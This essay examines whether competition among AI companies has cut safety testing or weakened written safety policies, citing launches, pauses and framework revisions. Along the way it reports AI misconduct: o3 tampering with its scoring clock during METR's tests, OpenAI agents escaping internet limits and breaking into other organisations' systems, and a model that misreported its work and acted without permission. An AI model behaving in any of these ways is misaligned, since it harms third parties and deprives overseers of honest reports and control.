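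The game also differs from the models in who gets hurt. In the game, a setback hit only the winner, while the runner-up kept what they had earned, and a participant could avoid setbacks entirely by playing Safe. In the models, a catastrophe reaches everyone, so quitting offers no protection and firms may race at an expected loss. An AI company likewise can't be sure of avoiding a catastrophe by being careful itself.

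Values also played no part in the experiment. The participants were strangers competing for £2, with no reason to think that the other person would do something terrible with the prize. Their enmity, in Armstrong's sense, came entirely from the money. An experimenter could test the effect of values by giving the winner's prize to a cause that the loser either supports or opposes, and seeing whether opponents cut more corners than allies.

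Even a better game could not measure how many weeks of testing a company gives up when a rival announces a launch. A person in the experiment had two minutes for each decision and nobody to consult. A developer has months, as well as lawyers, safety staff, customers and a reputation to protect, which may make it more careful. But it also has investors to satisfy, a far larger prize to win and so many people involved in a release that perhaps none of them feels responsible for it.

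## Has competition shortened testing or brought releases forward?

In several cases a rival's move seems to have changed when an AI company released a product, and in a few it probably reduced testing. The evidence is uneven because companies usually publicize safety delays but not rushed releases, so most of what outsiders know about rushing comes from unnamed employees, who may have grievances. Timing alone is weak evidence that one company was reacting to another, because companies that each release a new model every few months will often launch close together by chance.

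### ChatGPT and the chatbot that Anthropic held back

The best-supported case is ChatGPT. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's leaders heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as fast as they could. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on November 30. Reuters reported these events in June 2026, citing four people familiar with them, in a story carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rumours may have brought the product forward by more than three months.

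*The New York Times* had published a similar account in February 2023. It reported that executives wanted a chatbot within two weeks because they worried that rivals would release one first, and because user feedback would help them improve GPT-4. The two accounts support each other, though the reporters may have spoken to some of the same people.

Some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, one of the company's founders, was building a chat interface. ChatGPT ran on a GPT-3.5 model, and software developers could already pay to use similar models. The rush therefore made little new capability available, but it left less time to consider what millions of ordinary people would do with a chatbot. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later said that the board learned of the release from Twitter.

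At the time, Anthropic was still using its first Claude only for safety research. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that the company had also feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI and given the world a few more months. This fits Anthropic's 2023 statement that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and was careful about how it demonstrated them.

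If Reuters is right, rumours about Anthropic's chatbot helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to avoid. Anthropic's restraint couldn't reassure OpenAI, because OpenAI's leaders evidently didn't count on Anthropic to wait. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, such restraint might have reassured a rival.

### Google's response

ChatGPT then changed what Google was willing to release. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had let the public try it only in narrow demonstrations. CNBC reported that in December 2022 Pichai and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff the company had to be more cautious than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. A few weeks later *The New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and proposed a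 "green lane" to get products through ethics reviews faster.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. Bloomberg reported in April that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled members of her own team who thought Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

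This is better evidence than a launch date, because the presentation described a change in Google's own tolerance for risk, and the change came straight after a competitor's success. But much of the risk Google had been avoiding was embarrassment. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in its first advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. A company can become less careful about wrong answers and still be just as careful about catastrophes, which Bard was far too weak to cause.

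### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out while taking longer to release GPT-4, a much stronger model that it finished training in August 2022 and launched in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and tests, says OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. One reason was a fear that "racing dynamics" would lower safety standards, so in this case worry about the race slowed OpenAI down.

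OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the launch of GPT-4 might affect the race between AI developers. The forecasters predicted that the race would accelerate less if OpenAI waited another six months or announced the model more quietly. OpenAI didn't wait, and Microsoft had already been running GPT-4 in Bing for several weeks before the official launch.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that the company had sent out invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it hadn't cut corners. The employees complained that the company had fixed the launch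 date and made the tests fit it. That could happen without any rival, although the date suggests that OpenAI wanted to launch before Google's conference.

The *Financial Times* made the most serious allegation on April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models, in some cases less than a week, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one person who was testing o3 called this "reckless". The sources blamed OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its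 dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4, including making the model safer, took six months in all, while particular testers had a few days with o3. The usual summary, that testing fell from six months to a few days, therefore compares different things. OpenAI had shown an earlier version of o3 in December 2024 and invited outside researchers to apply for access, so it had almost four months to examine the model as it developed.

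The record of outside testing also doesn't show a steady decline. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. Two months later, METR worked on o3 for 15 days, again with earlier versions of the model, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). The team that tested GPT-4 for dangerous autonomy, from which METR later grew, didn't get the final version either.

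METR said it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have drawn better performance out of the model, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It still found that o3 sometimes cheated. In one test, METR told o3 to make a piece of software run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the clock so that it recorded an impossibly short time. Across all tasks, o3 tried to cheat in about 1 percent of attempts.

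OpenAI said in its defence that it had automated much of its testing. This is plausible, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, which would take people weeks. But automated tests find the failures their designers thought of, and they can miss a trick like o3's unless somebody asks why a score is so high. METR also found o3 more capable than any other public model and ahead of the existing trend, so OpenAI couldn't argue that it was too small a step to need much testing.

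OpenAI probably did give some testers less time than they needed, and the people closest to the work thought competition was the reason. It's less clear that this made o3 more dangerous. METR didn't think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It also thought testing a finished model gives only limited assurance, however long the testing lasts, and suggested testing models during training as well.

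### Grok 4 and the missing safety report

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a report on its safety tests. It had trouble enough that week, since the previous version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X the day before. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the missing report. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless. Both worked for competitors, but neither needed inside knowledge to see that the document wasn't there.

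xAI published a report on August 20, six weeks after the launch. Google had done something similar that spring, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Google called the early version experimental, although anyone could use it.

A missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said at the time that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. But xAI hadn't published the results, so customers and other researchers had to take this on trust in the first weeks after the model's release.

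Whether competition caused the delay is less clear. Writing up test results takes a few people a few weeks, and a company in a hurry can put it off without losing sales. But xAI was a young company with a small safety staff and an owner who dislikes outside supervision, and it might have been just as late with no rivals. No known document or witness links the missing report to a competitor's launch. The case is therefore good evidence that a frontier developer could skip a customary precaution, but weak evidence about why it did so.

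### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down while its closest competitor said it didn't need to, which is the opposite of what one would expect in a race to the bottom. OpenAI acted after its AI agents repeatedly got past the limits on their internet access, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI says it can't rule out that its coming model, Astra, has "critical" hacking ability, and slows its development |
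| August 14 | Anthropic says it needn't pause its most capable models if it follows the safeguards in its 186-page risk report |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September 28 | OpenAI says it won't release GPT-6.1 Astra |
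| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training, without live internet access |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the newest models it meant to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Many research projects stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI moved safety research first. The expense and delays suggest that OpenAI was not acting only for publicity.

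Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the two companies had swapped their usual roles. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. Its heads of safety systems and ethics had both recently left. If Freedman is right, competition for staff made OpenAI more careful, which is one way a race to the top can work. OpenAI also had simpler reasons to pause, since its agents had harmed other companies and it could hardly go on training stronger ones on the same systems.

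Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the slowdown delayed GPT-6 Astra. The company released the model 27 days after announcing the slowdown, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the planned release date was unclear at the time of the announcement. The delay may have been several weeks or only a few days. OpenAI may have put a large effort into new safeguards and finished them quickly, or it may have felt it couldn't wait any longer, with Anthropic ahead in sales and both companies preparing to sell shares. The earlier schedule would help to show which explanation is right, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

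During the September pause, which lasted eleven days, OpenAI also stopped running its most capable models internally, as EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports. The company used AI agents to search its training systems for weaknesses. They found some in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had already tightened these systems after the July attack on Hugging Face, so a developer that relied on its first round of repairs would have kept training powerful models on systems that were still insecure.

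These are the clearest cases so far of a leading developer giving up speed for safety on its own, but they were short and came after things had gone wrong. OpenAI appears to have been willing to stop when it had proof of danger, which is a less demanding rule than waiting for evidence of safety. It has since moved towards the stricter rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and accepts that this slows its releases.

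### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6. In internal tests, the new model was better than GPT-6 at finishing difficult tasks without help. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking the user's permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account published in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's new head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

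The day before its annual conference for software developers, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a finished model. It has often launched new products at the conference, where it competes with Anthropic for customers. Mowshowitz observed in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was already ahead. OpenAI held its model back even though, in the formal models, a developer that has fallen behind is the one most tempted to cut corners.

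Paying customers would have noticed both faults, though. A business doesn't want an assistant that lies about its work or uses tools without permission. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the "normal course" of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Even a company that cared only about profit might have cancelled it. A harder test of a company's caution would be a model that customers loved but that had failed an evaluation for some rare and catastrophic behaviour.

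The delay was also modest. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, so it mainly lost the final stage of work. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale in November. But nobody knows whether OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 if it had found the faults a year earlier, before the summer's incidents and the government's attention.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic delayed the general sale of a powerful model. On April 7, 2026, it disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair important software before criminals had a similar tool, then released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a product manager who works with Anthropic's researchers, told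 Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June launch.

Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales. As with the first Claude, it held back when its competitive position was strong. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that Anthropic may be less careful if it falls behind.

Restricting the release also had advantages for Anthropic. News of a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the company's other models. A few dozen customers also need much less computing power than millions do, and Anthropic was so short of computing power that it rented SpaceX's data centres the next month. Anthropic may still have sincerely feared what hackers would do with Mythos. The danger was also unusually easy to prove, because the makers of the software could confirm that the flaws Mythos had found were real. It is much harder to demonstrate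 that an AI system might one day deceive its developers, and a company that holds back a model for that reason will find it harder to justify the lost sales to its investors.

### Models that companies use before they release them

Mythos and GPT-6.1 both illustrate a problem with judging a developer's caution by its release dates. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but the developer's staff can keep using it. If the model helps them build its successor, the company may lose some sales but still gain on its competitors.

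In September 2026, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's products were therefore at least one model behind what it had developed.

Internal use has also caused many of the known problems. Mint reports that many of the reported incidents with OpenAI's agents involved models the company never meant to release. Longer testing before launch wouldn't have prevented these incidents. In another case, OpenAI gave its staff an unreleased model, withdrew it when problems appeared, and later restored limited access with new controls. The company concluded that tests before deployment are essential but that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss," IT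 Brief New Zealand reports. This supports OpenAI's argument for learning from use, but it also means that the first people to encounter a model's unexpected behaviour may be employees with access to valuable systems.

Competition could shorten the checks before internal use as easily as those before a launch. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour when staff heavily use a model internally that it has rated "High" for hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI hadn't put the required safeguards in place, and some raised the same doubt in July. OpenAI disputed the February claim, saying the requirement was narrower than its critics thought. Neither complaint establishes that a rival's progress caused any lapse.

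Since the summer, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to customers. The first review may affect the race more, because it can delay a model that is already useful to the company's researchers. OpenAI hasn't said how long these reviews take, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the company shortens them when Anthropic or Google pulls ahead.

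## Have written safety promises been weakened because of competitors?

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the industry's best-known safety promise, which was to stop building stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, and gave competition as a main reason. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already reserved the right to adjust their precautions in response to what rivals did. Safety frameworks are better evidence than release dates in one way, because a company that rewrites its rules usually explains why, and anyone can compare the old text with the new.

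### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic based its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 on if-then rules. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards ready. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined and hoped to fill them in as it learned more.

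In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic allowed itself an exception in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, describes Anthropic's example, in which a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards wouldn't have qualified as an emergency.

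In version 2, of October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The other developer didn't have to be a bad actor, and no catastrophe had to be near. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would press the US government to regulate the danger.

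Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, put the exception for rivals' actions in a footnote. Its opening summary still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the promise held whatever rivals did.

Anthropic also loosened the policy for reasons unrelated to rivals. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Until then it had exempted only insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main danger at this level came from the many users who might trick a model into helping them. It made the change just before it had to meet the standard, which it activated later that month.

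### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to work towards the industry-wide recommendations but says it can't commit to following them alone.

Anthropic kept protection against biological and chemical weapons, at ASL-3 strength or better, on its own list. It moved to the industry list both security strong enough to keep state hackers from stealing a model and the duty to argue, once AI could do much of Anthropic's research, that the company had reduced the risk from models with harmful aims of their own. Anthropic gave up its promise to have stronger safeguards ready before it built more dangerous models, but it didn't remove any safeguard already in place.

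In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers unreleased models too if they add significant new dangers. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on. By April it had met two of them. It had launched experimental information security projects, for which it then set more detailed goals, and had finished an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

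The timing is a reason for suspicion. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make that argument once a model could do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 then removed the threshold.

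Anthropic probably didn't rewrite the policy to escape this one test. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pushing for it since February 2025, and Anthropic voluntarily published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. But the old rule would probably have begun to constrain Anthropic within a model or two.

### Appendix A: what Anthropic promises if rivals are careful

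The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4 (July 8, 2026), contains the company's commitments about competitors in Appendix A. The strongest of them apply only to "highly capable" models. Models meet that definition if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress is running at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research, and is likely to accelerate further.

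Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3). A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which puts the company near this threshold. Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached the threshold, and METR's estimate doesn't settle the question because METR looked at well-defined tasks, while the policy refers to AI's abilities as a whole.

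Appendix A describes three situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then produce a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It must delay development and release until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then be at least as careful as they are, as far as it can tell, and delay until it is.
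- A competitor has adopted a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic has two close competitors, one careful and one careless. The appendix doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait, because it isn't alone in front and its competitors aren't all careful. The same is true if Anthropic can't find out how careful they are, which it expects to happen often. The appendix therefore binds Anthropic when it has little to lose by waiting or when everyone else is careful too, but not in a close race with a careless rival, where the formal models predict the most pressure to cut corners.

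Anthropic can still choose to wait, as the policy has stated explicitly since April. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause even where the appendix doesn't require one.

Anthropic must also justify going ahead if it concludes that AI is imposing a high risk on the world but continues partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway. In the Risk Report, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the trust that elects some of the directors must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve it.

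### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability and sets two thresholds for each: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" ability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with "Critical" ability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards for the Critical level, the framework requires it to halt further development.

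The clause on rivals applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
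- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It stays more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it.

Anthropic's Appendix A has no public-notice rule of this kind and no promise to stay safer than the worst rival, so OpenAI's clause is stricter as written. But how much the clause requires depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has none, almost any filter would be an improvement.

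The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it may not, because once one dangerous model is widely available, each additional one adds less risk than the last. Every developer could honestly report that its own contribution was small while the total risk kept growing.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much this affected the group's judgment.

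OpenAI drew criticism for its blog post about the change, in which it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) named Max Tegmark among the critics. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which rates AI companies on safety. OpenAI had at least told the public in advance how it would react to a careless rival.

The Critical threshold became relevant to Astra in August 2026. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's own rules required a complete halt or just a slowdown, because OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. A threshold constrains a company only weakly when tests can't show whether a model has crossed it.

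### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind had made more of its framework depend on what rivals did than OpenAI did. It presented some precautions in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless other developers took them too. It also said that its own adoption of the framework's procedures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's version 3 is close to this position, which Google had taken a year earlier with much less public attention. Google had less to retract because it had never been known for promising to pause.

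Under the framework it published in February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack if it couldn't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this commitment depend on what else is available. If a rival released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own no longer enabled anything new, and continue developing it without changing its rules or announcing an exception. Meta was giving its models away at the time, so it had a practical reason to consider what people could already download.

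### One missing safeguard, worked through

Suppose a developer has built a model that can do all of its research, but can't yet show that the model won't sabotage the systems it helps to build. The developer has one serious rival. Under Anthropic's version 3.4 and OpenAI's version 2, its duties would be:

| The rival | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Three months behind | Delay until the argument is ready or the lead is gone, if three months doesn't count as "soon" | Halt development |
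| Level or ahead, with strong safeguards | Match the rival's safeguards, and delay until it does | Halt development |
| Level or ahead, with weak safeguards | No required delay, but explain the decision and, if the rival is a major reason for it, get approval from the board and the trust | Halt, or adjust the requirements if all the conditions of the clause hold |

Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead". If it decides that a rival three months behind will have a comparable model soon, its lead no longer requires it to delay, and it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that the rival is careful. Commercial pressure gives a developer a reason to read "soon" that way. Even if Anthropic decides that three months isn't soon, the required delay can't last much longer than that unless the rival slows down too.

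Under both policies, what a developer may do depends on whether its rival is careful, regardless of whether the rival is level or ahead. The developer will often find it hard to establish how careful the rival is. If Anthropic can't tell, it may proceed, but OpenAI has to stop, because its clause requires proof that the rival is careless.

This example assumes a model that has plainly crossed both companies' thresholds, but the companies would also notice the danger at different times. Anthropic's threshold can take effect when the pace of progress doubles, while the comparable OpenAI test requires new generations of models to arrive in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months. At today's estimated pace, Anthropic could reach its threshold well before OpenAI met that test.

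In every row, Google's 2025 wording would let the company consider what other AI developers were doing. Meta's 2025 framework didn't cover automated research.

Anthropic's policy is stricter, however, if the missing safeguard is a filter that stops a model from helping novices make a known pathogen. Anthropic has promised to keep that protection whatever its rivals do, whereas OpenAI could use its adjustment clause to relax it. Anthropic's policy is therefore firmer about the precautions the company already has, while OpenAI's is firmer about those no company has yet.

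### Why Anthropic says it changed

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one careful company stopped and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that commitments by one company alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

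Even in a race, this argument holds only if a pause would last long enough for the company to lose its position, the company's presence at the frontier really makes others safer, and its pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. A delay of a few weeks would not clearly meet any of these conditions, but a pause of several years, which some of the old policy's higher levels might have required, would very probably meet at least the first.

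In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, which was inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it ended.

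The higher levels of the old policy may also have been impossible for any company to reach alone. RAND, an American research institute, has a security scale for AI models whose top level is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. It says that reaching this level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

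Karnofsky emphasizes such design flaws most. He says the old policy worked well when its goals were ambitious but achievable. It got many departments to cooperate on stopping users from tricking models into helping with biological weapons, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But staff couldn't see how to reach the higher levels, so they had little reason to try anything in particular.

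Karnofsky also thinks the commitment to pause distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, so everyone was under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He felt that pressure, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to make an unreasonable decision. This is one of the better arguments for the change, because it would apply even to a company with no rivals. Competition does add to the pressure, however, by making a halt more expensive.

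Anthropic calls the race a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from restraint, but Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as a chance to overtake it. Anthropic has offered to be careful whenever all its competitors are. If Karnofsky is right, that offer will seldom take effect, because one unwilling company is enough to cancel it. He himself expects little from Appendix A and sees it more as a signal of Anthropic's intentions than as a solution.

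### A promise dropped before anyone tested it

Anthropic dropped the promise because it feared that careless companies would overtake a careful one that paused. It concedes in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so nobody knows whether rivals would have raced ahead or paused too, or whether a pause would have alarmed governments.

Karnofsky replies that waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because a company that abandons a rule as soon as it becomes hard to keep teaches its rivals that such rules mean nothing. He also expects that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause based on ambiguous evidence would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its competitors raise money.

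Williams and Freund see more value in a pause, which they think would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Anthropic won't get the same reaction by publishing a Risk Report in which it admits that the risk is high and then defends going ahead.

Events since then partly support each side. Few people thought OpenAI deluded when it slowed down alone in August 2026, but its agents' break-ins were much stronger evidence than an ambiguous biology test. Anthropic carried on, as Kaplan had largely predicted competitors would, although Anthropic may have been right that its own safeguards were sufficient.

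The loss of trust is easier to see. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had broken the rule. But he argues that people had relied on its promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to coordinate later. The footnote is a partial defence, since from October 2024 Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones. But the 2023 policy had made no such exception for ordinary competitors. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression it had made a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and that the company is responsible for that impression.

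Losing trust also weakens the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he tries to start one. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. A written commitment attracts people this way only if they expect the company to keep it.

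Other companies could use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to do the same. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and many of them had copied Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that some will now weaken their promises without adding anything like Risk Reports. Competition would then have lowered standards at those companies as well as at Anthropic. But OpenAI's clause and Google's condition are older than version 3, so Anthropic's decision can't have prompted them.

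### GovAI's verdict

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they became more favourable after studying it. They think Anthropic had three choices, and they prefer the third. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could admit that it wouldn't pause alone and offer more openness instead.

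That judgment depends on their belief that Anthropic was never likely to pause. Anthropic replaced a rule about its conduct with one about what it publishes, and that exchange looks worse to someone who thought the old promise had even a modest chance of working.

The new openness also has limits. Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review at other times. In July Anthropic stopped requiring that the full reports go to all staff with ordinary clearance and set a minimum of 200 people instead. It said it did this because the company had grown and some of the material was very sensitive.

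Williams and Freund also say that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its strongest models. Neither would be much of a burden, and a rival's progress wouldn't justify breaking them. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem Anthropic describes, the company should campaign harder for it. That criticism became stronger after October, when the public learned that Anthropic's draft bill was weaker than its chief executive's proposals.

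### A pause without a promise

On November 30, 2026, nine months after it dropped the promise, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that some launches had to wait because the safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. The pause is close to what the 2023 policy would have required.

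Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security work. It plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to develop stronger ones. Amodei calls the delays costly and says the six weeks before training are a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. He still thinks halting AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

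The pause counts against the prediction that Anthropic would no longer let safety interfere with business. It also counts against the strongest form of Kaplan's argument, since a company evidently can slow down for a few weeks with no guarantee that its rivals will. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have cared more about the strength of the unreleased models than about the delay. How much the pause ultimately hurts Anthropic will depend on what OpenAI and Google release before it resumes.

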